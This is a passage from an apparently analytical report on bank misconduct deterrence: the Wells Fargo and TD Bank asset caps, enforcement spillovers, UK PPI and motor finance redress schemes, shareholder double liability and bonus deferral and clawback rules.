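An earlier restriction on the same bank worked much faster. In 2016, Wells Fargo twice failed a review of its plan for being wound down in a crisis, and regulators barred it from certain acquisitions and from setting up international units. It produced an acceptable plan within months. A single document is far easier to fix than the controls of a bank with more than 200,000 employees, and it is much easier to tell when the document is fixed.

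### What the cap cost

Levitt puts the cost at about $36 billion in missed profits over the first seven years, assuming Wells Fargo would otherwise have grown as fast as its main competitors and earned its usual margins. From the end of 2017 to early 2025, Wells Fargo's assets barely changed, while those of other large US banks grew by between 18.5% and 141.8%, according to *Wells Fargo's seven-year freeze sees rivals surge ahead*.

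The assumption is generous to the bank, since it might have lost customers after a scandal of this size even without a cap. But the $36 billion leaves out what the bank spent on repairs. Finance professor Siddharth Vij, who co-wrote a study of the cap, said in InsuranceNewsNet's *What's next for Wells Fargo as asset cap penalty ends* that Wells Fargo had lost 2.2% of all US bank deposits because of the cap. The exact cost is uncertain, but it was clearly much larger than the fines.

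Spread evenly over seven years, $36 billion is about $14 million a day. The table compares this with the 2016 penalty and two later ones, reported in InsuranceNewsNet's *$1 Billion Wells Settlement Finalized* and a Wells Fargo securities filing (2022).

| Date | Main subject | Penalty | Equivalent time under the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | Unauthorized accounts | $185m | 13 days |
| April 2018 | Car insurance and mortgage fees | $1bn | 71 days |
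| December 2022 | Car loans, deposit accounts and mortgages | $1.7bn | 121 days |

The cost varied over time. Banking Dive reported an estimate of only $4 billion in missed profits after two and a half years, though this assumed growth at the industry average. Most of the cost came later, as competitors' balance sheets grew rapidly during the pandemic. More than five years in, chief executive Charlie Scharf said the cap was "not a material limitation" because of trends in deposits and loan demand, as The Wealth Advisor's *Wells Fargo CEO Says Fed Asset Cap Will Cause Pain, Eventually* reports. The cap was therefore a harsher penalty in a boom than in a slump, regardless of how hard the bank was working on its controls.

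The cap also hurt Wells Fargo's customers. When the US government offered emergency loans to small businesses in 2020, the bank calculated that it could arrange only $10 billion before reaching the cap. The Federal Reserve loosened the cap for these loans, but the program's first $349 billion ran out within days. By then, Wells Fargo had arranged about $120 million.

### Why a cap gives a bank more reason to reform

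After a bank has paid a fine, its main financial reason to improve its controls is the chance of another fine. If better controls would cost $2 billion, and the bank thinks it has a 20% chance of getting caught again without them, they save money on average only if they would prevent a penalty of more than $10 billion.

Now suppose the bank is under a cap that costs it $5 billion a year. The same $2 billion is worth spending if it ends the cap about five months sooner. The bank doesn't have to estimate its chance of getting caught, because the regulator has already caught it and is checking its work. It also loses money every month, so it can't discount the loss as it would a penalty that might come in six years.

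An asset cap solves the problems of detection and speed in deterrence theory, but only after the first offense. A bank that has never faced a cap still has to guess how likely one is. Wells Fargo's investors were slow to see the danger. According to Levitt, more analysts raised their ratings of the bank than lowered them in the months after the Federal Reserve imposed the cap.

The cap also gives the bank a reason to satisfy its regulator, but this leads to reform only if the regulator can tell whether controls work or merely look good on paper. Outside reviews can help the regulator judge this, although the bank hires the reviewers and the Federal Reserve only has to find them acceptable.

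Like a fine, a cap may not hurt the people responsible. Tim Sloan, the chief executive when the cap began, resigned in 2019, and Scharf inherited a problem that others had created. Scharf had good reason to solve it, since he couldn't expand the bank otherwise. But an executive who expects to leave before a cap takes effect has little reason to fear it.

### What the bank changed, and why the cap ended

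Under Scharf, Wells Fargo hired thousands of people to oversee risks and controls. They mapped the bank's processes and gave each repair to an executive, who had to defend the work before a panel. The panel scored the work from 1 to 100, and executives with low scores had to redo some of it.

Not all of the improvement was due to the cap. Wells Fargo had elected six new independent directors in 2017 and separated the jobs of chairman and chief executive, as BankBeat reported when the cap began. It was also under orders from two other regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the CFPB. Nobody can isolate the cap's effect, because there is no identical bank that faced those orders without a cap.

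The Federal Reserve removed the cap after reviewing the outside experts' work and assessing the bank's governance and risk management itself. The Federal Reserve (2025) said the bank had met all the conditions. Michael Barr, a member of the Federal Reserve's board, credited focused managers, strong oversight by the bank's directors and strict supervision (Reg Report, *Fed removes growth restriction on Wells Fargo*, 2025).

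Politics may have contributed to the decision. Many people expected the new Trump administration to ease bank regulation, and Sheila Bair, a former head of the FDIC, said months earlier that she hoped the decision wouldn't be political. Barr's support makes a purely political decision less likely, because he had stepped down as the board's head of supervision to avoid a clash with that administration.

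The second outside review led to the end of the whole order in 2026. By then, Wells Fargo had no public orders outstanding for the first time in at least 15 years, according to Bloomberg's *Wells Fargo Free of Consent Orders for First Time in 15 Years* (2026). This is good evidence that the bank repaired its controls to its regulators' standards. It is weaker evidence that employees now mistreat fewer customers. Showing that would require something like the random checks of sales described earlier. The $1.7 billion penalty of 2022 doesn't show whether mistreatment has fallen, because most of the cases behind it had been open for several years.

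A cap on size also leaves a bank free to take more risk with the assets it has. At Wells Fargo, risk-weighted assets rose from 64.6% to 65.8% of total assets in 2018, according to *Constrained by Fed cap, RWA density rises at Wells Fargo*. But this is weak evidence that the bank took more risk, because it shrank by $56 billion that year and its risk-weighted assets fell in dollar terms.

### The cap on TD Bank

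In October 2024, the OCC imposed a similar cap on the US retail business of TD Bank, a Canadian bank that had failed to stop money laundering. The cap limits the combined assets of TD's two US banking subsidiaries to $434 billion. TD Bank Group (2024) told investors that it doesn't cover the investment bank or the Canadian business. TD also had to pay $3.09 billion in penalties, Banking Dive reported.

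The OCC's *Consent Order* (2024) against TD is stricter than the Wells Fargo order. The cap on TD's growth stays until the bank has complied with the entire order, whereas Wells Fargo could grow again after its first outside review. TD also needs permission to open any new branch, and before it pays a dividend, its board must certify that the bank has put enough money and staff into remediation.

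If TD misses its deadline for complying, the OCC can also make it cut its assets by up to 7%, and by up to another 7% for each further year of delay. The first cut could take about $30 billion from its $434 billion in assets. TD therefore can't simply stay at its present size and put off complying.

So far, the cap hasn't stopped TD from earning more in the United States. *For TD Bank, US is source of both profits and headaches* (Place, 2026) reported in August that TD's US profits were growing rapidly and that the bank still planned to open 100 branches there. A capped bank can increase its profits by replacing assets that earn little with assets that earn more. For example, raising the return on $434 billion of assets from 0.8% to 1% a year would increase profits by a quarter.

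TD was still working on its money-laundering controls in December 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. remediation efforts remain a priority for TD Bank as it reports* (2026). It is too early to judge the result, since most of the cost to Wells Fargo came after the first two years.

TD's record is evidence against general deterrence. The OCC found that the bank had been processing highly suspicious transactions since at least 2020, when Wells Fargo had already been under its cap for two years. The cap evidently didn't deter TD enough. But few people in 2020 expected it to last until 2025, so it may deter other banks more now.

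Levitt reports that Citigroup's shares fell 5% in October 2024 after its chief executive answered vaguely when asked whether the bank was under a secret cap. The chief executive then denied that it was. Other factors may have contributed to the fall, but investors seem to have come to fear a cap.

Other banks may find it hard to learn which failures lead to an asset cap, and therefore what they should fix. American Banker's *TD Bank settlement shows that asset caps are here to stay* reports that the OCC's language implied TD was a repeat offender, the type of bank the agency's acting head had earlier said might deserve restrictions. But it also reports complaints that the OCC documented too little of what it had done before it imposed the cap.

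### What other banks learn from an order

Caiazza, Cotugno and colleagues (2018), in *The spillover effect of enforcement actions on bank risk-taking*, studied how regulators' lending-related sanctions affected banks that had not been sanctioned. Much like the sanctioned banks, these banks got rid of problem loans and lent less. How far they did so depended on how similar they were to the sanctioned banks.

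Similar banks may have reacted because they feared the regulator, or because the sanction drew their attention to similar bad loans of their own.

Gopalan, Hann and Mazur (2020), in *Regulatory Supervision through Deterrence*, found a clever way to separate the two. American banks have different regulators, so an order against one bank should mean different things to its peers depending on who supervises them:

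| What peers learn from the order | Peers with the same regulator | Peers with another regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Local conditions are riskier than they thought | Respond | Respond |
| The regulator is likely to act against them too | Respond | Don't respond |
| The regulator is too busy to watch them | Don't respond | Don't respond |

Gopalan and colleagues used difference-in-differences over the three years after an order and found that peers with the same regulator improved relative to other peers, which fits the second row. The effect was larger when they left out the crisis years, perhaps because banks could raise capital more easily in normal times. It also varied with the importance of the sanctioned bank and of its peers.

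So peers appear to respond to what they learn about their own regulator from an order. In Becker's terms, they raise their estimate of the probability of detection. An order may raise that estimate more than a fine for old misconduct does, because most orders follow an examination and peers know that examiners will visit them too.

Banks with different regulators also differ in other ways, so the comparison is imperfect. In 2019, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation supervised 3,459 banks, the OCC 1,115 and the Federal Reserve 788. The comparison will also understate an order's total effect if the order frightens some banks with a different regulator. Comparisons of fined banks with their peers can have the same problem.

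Both studies measure how safely banks lend or how well they could absorb losses. Neither shows that peer banks stopped mis-selling products or rigging benchmarks. Banks may well respond the same way to orders about misconduct, but a bank that expects an examination may deal with its bad loans first, because examiners can see them in its accounts.

*Law enforcement spillover effects in the financial sector* (Agarwal and Muckley, 2022) covers a wider range of offenses, but it measures British share prices rather than conduct. It found that when UK regulators acted against a financial firm, its shares fell and so did those of comparable firms. The result was the same whether comparable firms were defined by industry or by how likely they were to attract a sanction.

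Investors therefore seem to believe that an action against one firm is bad news for similar firms. They may expect more investigations or higher spending on compliance. Either would give managers a reason to take more care, but we can't tell from share prices whether they did.

Actions against individuals produced no significant share-price reaction, which makes sense if shareholders don't expect to pay for them. Such actions could still deter the other managers they are aimed at, whose fear of a personal penalty wouldn't show in their employer's share price.

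### Publishing the orders

Peers can learn from an order only if they hear about it. Until 1989, American regulators kept most of their orders secret. When the deposit insurer proposed publishing them in 1985, it received 768 letters, only 57 of them in favor. Banks warned that publication would cause runs. Congress required publication four years later, after a wave of failures among savings and loan associations.

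Kleymenova and Tomy compared severe orders from before and after this change. They couldn't obtain the secret orders, so they used the public notices that regulators issued after 1989 when ending old orders. Each notice named the bank and gave the date of the original order.

After regulators began publishing orders, banks that received one lost 3.2% to 7% of their deposits relative to banks that had received a secret order. Deposits above the insured limit fell sharply, as expected from customers who could lose money if the bank failed. Banks that received wider press coverage lost more deposits. The banks also modestly improved their capital ratios and asset quality. Publishing an order therefore adds a second penalty, which depositors impose at no cost to the regulator.

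Congress gave regulators stronger powers at about the same time, which could account for some of the improvement. No later notice recorded secret orders that ended before the law took effect, perhaps because the bank had failed, so the sample omits them. Kleymenova and Tomy limited this problem by going back only four years before the change.

The same gap affects their most striking result, that regulators were five times as likely to issue a severe order once such orders were public. If secret orders are missing from the data, the increase would look larger than it was. But a real increase is plausible, because a regulator that ignores a failing bank has more to explain when its record is public.

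Regulators also began to rely more on problems that outsiders could see. Before 1989, a bank with many bad assets (at the 75th percentile) was 1.27 times as likely to receive an order as a bank with few (at the 25th). Afterwards, it was 1.81 times as likely. This made it easier for other banks to predict what would lead to an order. But a regulator that concentrates on visible problems will have less time for misconduct that never appears in a bank's accounts.

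## Compensation paid to customers

A mis-sold insurance policy appears in a bank's accounts as profit rather than as a bad asset, and regulators may hear about it only when customers complain. In Britain, banks have paid far more in compensation to those customers than in fines for mis-selling.

### How mass redress works

A single customer with a grievance can complain or sue. When banks have treated millions of people badly in the same way, the authorities need a procedure that covers all of them. In Britain, where the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has regulated how financial firms treat customers since 2013, it has five steps:

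1. **Finding a breach.** A court or regulator decides that firms broke the rules. (No-fault compensation, which is an option for harm done by AI, would skip this step.)
2. **Defining who is eligible.** Someone has to specify the products, the dates and the features of a sale that made it unfair.
3. **Calculating the loss.** The usual aim is to put customers where they would have been without the breach. For a useless insurance policy, that means the premiums plus interest. For an overpriced loan, someone has to estimate what a fair price would have been.
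4. **Paying.** Either customers complain and the firm answers each one, or the firm searches its records and contacts them.
5. **Appeal.** A customer who disagrees with the firm can go to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes at no cost to the customer. Its final decision binds the firm if the customer accepts it.

A regulator can decide once for a whole industry which customers are eligible and how to measure their loss, or leave firms and the Ombudsman to decide complaint by complaint. British regulators mostly relied on complaints for payment protection insurance (PPI), but the FCA is trying to run a single scheme for car loans.

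### Redress as a deterrent

Redress grows with the number of victims. A bank that overcharges 10,000 customers by £250 each owes £2.5m, and a bank that overcharges a million customers by the same amount owes £250m. Nobody has to decide what size of penalty suits a large bank, so redress is less likely than the American fines to be proportionally smaller for larger banks.

Compensation also gives customers a reason to look for breaches, and other companies a reason to do so on their behalf in return for a share of the money. This makes breaches more likely to be found even if the regulator inspects no more banks than before.

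However, redress comes late and may only return what the bank gained. Suppose a bank gains £100m by overcharging. Six years later it has to repay the money with simple interest of 3% a year, and three-quarters of the customers claim. It pays £88.5m, which is worth about £56m at the time of the overcharging if the bank discounts future money at 8% a year. The bank still gains about £44m, even though it was certain to be caught.

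With other products, redress can exceed the bank's gain. A bank that refunds a £1,000 insurance premium may have kept only £600 of it, because it spent the rest on sales commissions and claims.

Firms that have closed also don't pay redress. The Financial Services Compensation Scheme paid £898m to customers for mis-selling by defunct firms from 2010–11 to 2014–15, according to *Financial services mis-selling* (2016), an evaluation by the National Audit Office, which audits British public spending for Parliament. Levies on surviving firms fund the scheme, so careful firms helped pay for mis-selling by careless ones.

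### Payment protection insurance

Payment protection insurance (PPI) covered loan repayments if the borrower fell ill or lost their job. Banks sold it in large volumes from about 1990 to 2009, often to people for whom it was unsuitable. A parliamentary commission later blamed the banks' staff incentives, under which employees earned high rewards for selling a lot and could lose their jobs for not selling. The National Audit Office thought many firms had judged that the immediate benefits of mis-selling outweighed the likely cost of fines and compensation, the calculation that deterrence theory would predict.

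The compensation bill grew as customers complained. The Ombudsman received 1.49 million complaints about PPI between 2001 and January 2016, 93% of them since 2010, and tripled in size to handle them. By November 2015, firms had handled more than 16.5 million complaints themselves and upheld three-quarters. They had paid £22.2bn since April 2011 to more than 12 million customers, or roughly £1,800 each. The FCA set a deadline of August 2019 for new complaints, and firms paid about £38bn in total.

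Much of this growth came from claims management companies, which pursue compensation for customers in return for a share of it. They brought around 80% of the PPI complaints that reached the Ombudsman. The National Audit Office estimated they took between £3.8bn and £5bn of the £22.2bn. This was a bad deal for customers who could have complained for free. But a bank pays the same whoever ends up with the money, and some of these customers would probably never have complained on their own. The companies may well have made redress a stronger deterrent as a result.

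Banks could also save money by rejecting valid complaints if enough customers gave up. Many people did not pursue a complaint because they thought it would achieve nothing or be too stressful. The FCA fined Lloyds £117m over its complaint handling. The Ombudsman sided with the customer in 62% of the mis-selling cases it decided from April 2013. That figure covers only disputed cases, so it doesn't measure how often banks got it wrong overall.

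Most of the compensation came after banks had stopped selling PPI in large volumes, so it can't be the main reason they stopped. It could still have discouraged them from mis-selling something else.

### What the auditor found

The FCA imposed £298m of fines for mis-selling between April 2013 and late 2015. The £22.2bn of PPI compensation was about 75 times as much. The comparison is inexact because the compensation figure starts two years earlier and the fines cover other products as well. But fines were smaller before 2013, averaging £1.2m each compared with £8.5m afterwards, so including the earlier ones would change the ratio little.

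The National Audit Office concluded that fines and redress together "appear to have substantially reduced" firms' financial incentives to mis-sell. Part of its evidence came from a questionnaire sent to 20 firms, of which 15 replied. Nine said they had acted to reduce incentives for mis-selling. One of these, for example, had stopped using sales targets to assess its staff, and based 40% of the assessment on customers' experience. Of the other six, four said the question didn't apply to them, one had changed nothing and one didn't answer it.

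Of the ten firms that gave a relevant answer, nine reported a change. But they were describing their own conduct to a public auditor, and the five firms that didn't reply may have had less to report. The firms attributed most of the changes partly or mainly to the FCA, which had also been supervising them and writing rules on bonuses, so it's impossible to tell from their answers how much was due to redress.

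The FCA's 2014 review partly supports what the firms said. It found that all the largest retail banks had changed their incentive schemes, but about one in ten firms with sales teams still had schemes with features that made mis-selling more likely. Managers told the auditor that changing a firm's culture was hard, partly because middle managers had earned their promotions by meeting sales targets.

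Customers' complaints to financial firms about mis-selling rose from 0.9 million in 2010 (25% of all complaints) to 2.7 million in 2014 (59%). But 2.3 million of the 2014 complaints were about PPI, which banks had mostly sold before 2010. The increase reflects customers finding out through successful redress that they could get their money back, so it is not good evidence that selling got worse.

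Complaints about mis-selling of other products are a better guide. There were 256,000 in 2012, 241,000 in 2013 and 370,000 in 2014. The National Audit Office saw no clear trend in these figures, and three years are too few to establish one.

### Why the auditor could not tell whether mis-selling had fallen

The FCA's figures on complaints to firms didn't show when the disputed sales took place. Suppose a firm receives 1,000 complaints in one year, 400 of them about sales made in the previous 12 months. Two years later it receives 1,500 complaints, but only 200 are about sales made in the previous 12 months. A regulator that sees only the totals would conclude that the firm was getting worse, even though complaints about recent sales had fallen by half.

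Sale dates would have helped a lot, but recent mis-selling would still have been undercounted, because it takes time to discover.

The law also prevented the FCA from showing the auditor confidential information about individual firms, so the auditor couldn't check whether the nine firms had changed their incentive schemes or whether their sales had improved afterwards. The FCA had more information but had not combined it to measure whether mis-selling was falling.

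Amyas Morse, who led the National Audit Office, said the information available to his staff did not show "any clear reduction in the extent of mis-selling". This is weak evidence that redress failed, because mis-selling could easily have fallen without the drop being visible in the complaint figures.

### Car loans sold while the insurance bill came in

Motor finance is another test of whether PPI redress deterred anything, since many lenders were making unfair car loans at the same time. A car dealer often arranges the buyer's loan and receives a commission from the lender. Under a *discretionary commission arrangement*, the dealer could raise the buyer's interest rate to earn more commission, and many buyers didn't know this.

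The FCA's compensation scheme covers loans from April 2007 to November 2024. Its analyst briefing, the FCA's *Motor finance redress scheme* (2026), splits them at April 2014:

| | April 2007 to March 2014 | From April 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Loans eligible for compensation | 4.2m | 7.9m |
| Expected redress | £2.2bn | £5.3bn |
| Average interest rate with discretionary commission | 13.6% | 10.5% |
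| Average interest rate without it | 8.3% | 9.1% |

About two-thirds of the eligible loans began after March 2014, by which time banks had been paying PPI compensation on a huge scale for three years. Banks account for 57% of the scheme's expected cost, and lenders owned by carmakers account for most of the rest. So paying compensation on that scale for one product didn't stop banks from treating customers unfairly over another. Discretionary commission ended only when the FCA banned it in January 2021, which is a point in favor of rules set in advance.

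The bill may still have had some effect. The gap in interest rates between loans with and without discretionary commission narrowed from 5.3 percentage points to 1.4, so the practice seems to have become less costly for customers. Stronger competition or a change in who took out each type of loan could also explain this. Researchers could test whether PPI redress played a part by comparing lenders that had paid a lot of it with carmakers' lenders that had paid little or none.

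### The motor finance scheme

On August 1, 2025, the Supreme Court ruled on what lenders owed to customers who hadn't known about the commission on their loans. City AM's *Treasury sought to cap motor finance payouts, court filings claim* reports that the court rejected the claim that hidden commissions were automatically unlawful, but found that one customer's undisclosed commission had created an "unfair relationship". The FCA then had to work out which of the millions of other loans were also unfair.

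It answered on March 30, 2026. A loan qualifies if the lender failed to tell the customer about a discretionary commission arrangement, a high commission, or a contractual tie that gave the lender first refusal or exclusive rights. Exceptions include loans where the commission was very small or the customer paid no interest.

For most customers, compensation is the average of the commission and the customer's estimated loss, plus interest. The loss estimate assumes that a fair interest rate would have been 17% lower for loans from April 2014 and 21% lower for older ones. For example, if a customer paid £2,000 in interest on a 2018 loan that earned the dealer £800 in commission, cutting the interest by 17% would have saved about £340. The average of £340 and £800 is £570, and eight years of simple interest at the scheme's minimum rate of 3% brings the payment to about £707.

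The FCA (2026) expects 75% of eligible customers to take part and receive £7.5bn, an average of £829 per loan. Running the scheme would cost firms another £1.6bn, for a total of £9.1bn. If every eligible customer took part, redress would be about £10bn, so lenders can expect to keep around £2.5bn that they would otherwise pay.

The FCA designed the scheme to compensate customers, not to punish lenders. It caps about a third of payments, partly so that no customer ends up better off than if the lender had treated them fairly. That is a sensible aim for compensation, but it leaves out the extra amount that Arlen and Kraakman would add to account for breaches that are never detected.

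An efficient compensation scheme also reduces the penalty on lenders. The FCA estimates that handling the same complaints individually would cost them over £6bn more. Most of that money would go on administration and would not benefit customers, but a lender deciding whether to break the rules would have to count it as a cost.

### Suspension and errors

Three lenders (the finance arms of Volkswagen, Mercedes-Benz and Crédit Agricole) and the campaign group Consumer Voice have challenged the scheme in court. The lenders think it goes too far. Consumer Voice argues that it underpays customers by billions of pounds and leaves lenders with a windfall.

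In July 2026 the Upper Tribunal, the court hearing the case, suspended parts of the scheme on terms that the FCA and the challengers had agreed. Lenders must still gather data and tell some customers that they are owed nothing, but they don't have to calculate or pay compensation until the case ends. The hearing will run from February 16 to March 3, 2027. If the tribunal upholds the scheme and nobody appeals, payments should begin that year, about 20 years after customers with 2007 loans took them out. If the FCA has to consult on a new scheme, payments could start in 2028 or later, according to the FCA's *Motor finance scheme partially suspended*.

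Delaying compensation costs the lenders little. The FCA calculated that paying at the end of 2027 instead of 2026 would raise the total owed from £10.03bn to £10.35bn, or about 3%. A lender that discounts future money at 8% a year therefore gains from every year of delay, before legal costs. This doesn't prove that the lenders sued to gain time, and Consumer Voice, which wants larger payments, is also delaying compensation.

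On November 26, 2026, the FCA announced that it had put some loans in the wrong category when it calculated the 17% adjustment. It found the mistake while preparing its response to the legal challenges. *FCA admits motor finance categorisation errors* (Wraight, 2026) reports that the regulator expects the correct figure to be within one percentage point of 17% and the average effect to be under £10 per loan. The FCA also asked Barclays to pause the final settlements it had been offering customers.

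Even £10 on every eligible loan would come to only about £121m. But the mistake concerns a number the challengers were already disputing. Rose's *FCA in dock after admitting errors in motor finance redress scheme* (2026) reports that Consumer Voice said early indications suggest 17% is too low. Kevin Durkin, a lawyer who represents claimants, said his clients were getting an average of £1,800 through the courts. Durkin has an interest in attracting clients, and people with strong claims are more likely to sue, so his figure doesn't show that the typical customer would do better in court.

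### Whether lenders could have known

Lenders object that regulators and courts judge old loans by a standard nobody could have known at the time. If that is true, redress can't have deterred them, however large it is.

Some evidence supports the lenders. The Supreme Court overturned part of a lower court's ruling on the same loans, and a lender in 2012 could hardly have been certain about a question on which senior judges later disagreed. In 2026 the FCA used its own judgment to set the threshold for a "high" commission at 39% of the cost of credit and 10% of the loan, after first proposing 35% and 10%. *FCA 'worked backwards' to justify car finance redress, say lenders* (Norman, 2026) quotes Mercedes-Benz's complaint that the regulator began with the "erroneous conclusion" that such arrangements were harmful and then looked for a justification.

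The FCA replied to this kind of objection when it proposed the scheme in October 2025, saying that firms had broken "laws and regulations in force at the time" by failing to disclose important information. A lender could have protected itself without predicting the 39% threshold by telling customers how much commission the dealer was getting and how the dealer could increase it. Lenders in the FHA cases complained that even careful checks wouldn't protect them, but in this case disclosure would have been cheap and would have prevented most of the claims.

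The objection is also stronger for some loans than for others. At least 10.6 million of the 12.1 million eligible loans involved discretionary commission that the lender hadn't properly disclosed. Even without a court ruling, it is clear that customers would want to know if a dealer earns more by charging them more. The need for disclosure is less obvious when the dealer had a contractual tie to one lender but could not raise the rate.

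The date of the loan matters too. In November 2014, in *Plevin v Paragon Personal Finance*, the Supreme Court found that a lender had treated a borrower unfairly by not disclosing that commissions made up 71.8% of the price of her PPI policy. The commissions on most car loans were much smaller as a share of what the customer paid, so the ruling didn't settle what car lenders had to do. After it, though, no lender could reasonably assume that hidden commission carried no legal risk. Lenders therefore have a fair complaint about some of the older loans but a weak one about most of those made after 2014.

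The lenders could not have predicted the amount of compensation. City AM reports Volkswagen's argument that borrowers don't pay the commission, so there is nothing to "repay". That is a serious objection to the compensation formula, but a lender that had disclosed its commissions would owe little or nothing under any formula. Uncertainty about the size of a penalty weakens deterrence much less than uncertainty about what counts as a breach.

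Firms can become too cautious when they are unsure what counts as a breach. Some large firms told the National Audit Office that unclear rules could expose them to retrospective judgments, partly because the FCA relies mainly on rules while the Ombudsman decides what is fair. One said firms had become reluctant to introduce new products because regulators might later decide that the products had been mis-sold. Firms have an interest in saying this, but the retreat from FHA mortgages shows that uncertainty can have this effect.

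Lenders don't seem to have pulled back from car loans. They provided a record £41bn of motor finance in 2025, and Wraight reports that lending grew by 7% in the year to September 2026. The compensation is for old loans, and lenders know how to avoid the same claims on new ones.

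## Putting bankers' own money at risk

Shareholders pay for redress, as they do for fines, while the executives who approved the sales may keep their bonuses. Bankers used to have more of their own money at stake. For much of the 19th century, shareholders in British banks had unlimited liability, so creditors could pursue everything the shareholders owned. Most American bank shareholders had *double liability*, which meant that if the bank failed, they lost their investment and could owe up to the same amount again. The United States largely abandoned double liability in the 1930s.

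### Bankers and their wives' property

The best evidence that personal liability changes how bankers behave comes from American marriage law. *For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2018) studies national banks in New England from 1867 to 1880. A bank's president often ran it almost alone and owned many of its shares, 20% on average where records survive.

Under the old common law, a husband took over his wife's movable property, and his creditors could seize it. Between 1844 and 1862, all six New England states passed laws that protected a wife's property from her husband's creditors, but only for couples who married afterwards.

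Suppose a bank president has $20,000 of his bank's shares and $5,000 of other savings, and his wife has $25,000. If the bank fails, he loses the shares and can owe another $20,000. The authorities can collect all of that $20,000 if the couple married before the law, but only $5,000 if they married afterwards.

Because the states acted at different times and bankers married at different ages, Koudijs and colleagues could compare bank presidents of similar ages in the same county whose wives' property was protected with those whose wives' property was not. The table shows their estimates for banks in the same county, before any adjustment for age.

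| | Average bank | Difference if the president was protected |
|---|---|---|
| Loans and securities relative to capital, 1867–73 | 1.34 | +0.09 |
| Loans above the legal limit for one borrower, as a share of all loans | 6% | +4.1 points |
| Mortgages, as a share of all loans | 4% | +3.3 points |
| Profits in 1873–78, as a share of capital | 26% | −4.0 points |
| Change in deposits, 1873–78 | +1% | −12 points |

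Protected presidents therefore borrowed more and did worse in the depression that began in 1873. They also broke more rules, which makes the study relevant to misconduct as well as risk. The law barred national banks from making mortgage loans, though a bank could take a mortgage as extra security for a loan that had gone bad. Before the crisis, protected presidents had no more overdue loans than other presidents but wrote off fewer. The published version, Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran (2021), also reports more fraudulent loans under protected presidents.

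Elijah Drew, who founded a Boston bank in 1872, had this protection. His wife inherited $250,000, which his creditors couldn't touch because the couple had married after the Massachusetts law. Drew hid risky loans from the bank examiner and paid dividends against the examiner's advice. When the bank collapsed in 1877, regulators had a $140,000 claim against him and recovered nothing.

The effects on borrowing and losses were largest for presidents whose wives came from relatively rich families. These presidents had gained the most protection, which supports the view that liability was the cause.

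The comparison is imperfect because protected presidents were about ten years younger on average, and 45% of them had remarried, against 11% of the others. When Koudijs and colleagues adjusted for age and age at first marriage, the two effects on unlawful lending shrank by more than 30% and became only marginally significant, while the effects on profits and deposits persisted. When they compared the same bank under different presidents, the effect on borrowing halved, but this comparison relied on only 142 changes of president. They found no sign that bankers had timed their weddings to get protection, and only a slight, statistically insignificant tendency for riskier banks to hire protected presidents.

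Liability could also have made bankers too cautious to finance useful projects. Koudijs and colleagues examined whether about 900 manufacturers used steam power, which was expensive to install. Manufacturers in counties with more bank capital were more likely to use it, but it made no difference whether the local bank presidents were protected. Liability therefore doesn't seem to have held back investment, although this test covered only one technology.

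### What has changed since the 1870s

The average bank in the study had assets of only about twice its capital. Depositors had no insurance, so they had good reason to watch the bank, and no bank was large enough to expect a rescue. Koudijs and colleagues consider these conditions a strength, because they separate the effect of liability from the effect of government guarantees. But they also mean the effect may be much larger or smaller at a large modern bank.

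The presidents were also owners, and they earned a flat salary with no bonus. Most executives of large banks today own a tiny part of the business. Paying them in shares doesn't recreate double liability, because a modern shareholder can't lose more than the shares are worth. Koudijs and colleagues review research showing that banks whose managers owned more shares were less likely to fail in the crisis of 1893 but tended to do worse in 2008. They suggest that double liability and lower borrowing might explain the difference.

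Double liability was easy to trigger because regulators only had to prove that the bank couldn't pay its creditors, not that anyone had done wrong. Collecting the money was harder. In the 1870s regulators demanded $6.8 million from shareholders of failed banks and collected 41% of it, though the threat still seems to have worked as a deterrent.

### How deferral and clawback work

After 2008, many governments introduced a milder form of personal liability that puts bankers' pay at risk but not their other wealth. *Deferral* means paying part of a bonus years after the work. If misconduct or large losses come to light in the meantime, the bank can cancel the unpaid part (*malus*). *Clawback* means taking back a bonus already paid.

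In Britain, the rules cover *material risk-takers*, the staff whose decisions can seriously affect a bank's risks. *Measuring the effects of bank remuneration rules* (Sakalauskaite and Harris, 2022) explains how the rules have worked at the largest banks. A bank must defer at least 40% of a risk-taker's bonus, or 60% in some cases, and pay at least half of it in shares or something similar. Most banks used to defer bonuses for three years. In 2016, regulators raised the minimum to five or seven years for some senior staff, because misconduct often takes that long to surface.

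They have since loosened these rules. From October 2025, the minimum deferral is four years for everyone, and the 60% rate starts at £660,000 instead of £500,000, according to Lewis Silkin's *FCA and PRA joint policy reform for banks building societies* (2025). *PS21/25* shows that the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the safety of British banks, had first proposed five years for senior managers. A&O Shearman's *UK bankers remuneration reform* reports that banks can now start paying senior managers' deferred bonuses in installments from the time of the award, instead of waiting three years. Banks can apply the shorter period to bonuses already awarded but not yet paid.

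Suppose a bank defers £600,000 of a senior manager's bonus and pays it in equal yearly installments. The table shows how much the bank could still cancel if it discovered misconduct just after each year's payment.

| Misconduct discovered after | Seven-year rule | Four-year rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | £600,000 | £300,000 |
| 4 years | £360,000 | £0 |
| 6 years | £120,000 | £0 |

Many of the cases after 2008 took longer than four years to settle. Once the bank has paid the whole bonus, it has to rely on clawback. City AM reported a clawback period of up to ten years when the regulators confirmed the rules. Clawback is harder than malus because the bank has to recover the money from someone who may have spent it or gone to work for a competitor.

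The regulators did strengthen the link between pay and conduct in another way. The Bank of England's *PRA and FCA announce changes to banker bonuses for 2025* says the new rules strongly encourage banks to reflect risk management failures in bonuses. Banks should also consider whether the senior manager responsible has dealt with the supervisor's priorities. This could work faster than clawback, but it gives the bank more discretion.

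### American clawback rules

*Sanctioning Negligent Bankers* (Logue, Thomas and Zhang, 2026) describes American rules that cover less misconduct. Under a 2002 law, the SEC can recover up to a year of certain kinds of pay from a listed company's chief executive or chief financial officer if misconduct leads the company to correct its accounts. The SEC has rarely used this power, and mostly against executives already convicted of fraud.

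A newer SEC rule, which implements a 2010 law, requires listed companies to have their own clawback policies. These cover three years of pay and apply to current and former executives, whether or not they were at fault. But they still apply only when a company has to correct an error in its accounts. A bank that mis-sold insurance but recorded the premiums correctly would have nothing to correct, so its executives could keep their bonuses.

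The 2010 law also told regulators to restrict bank pay that encourages excessive risk. Fifteen years later, they still hadn't issued the rule.

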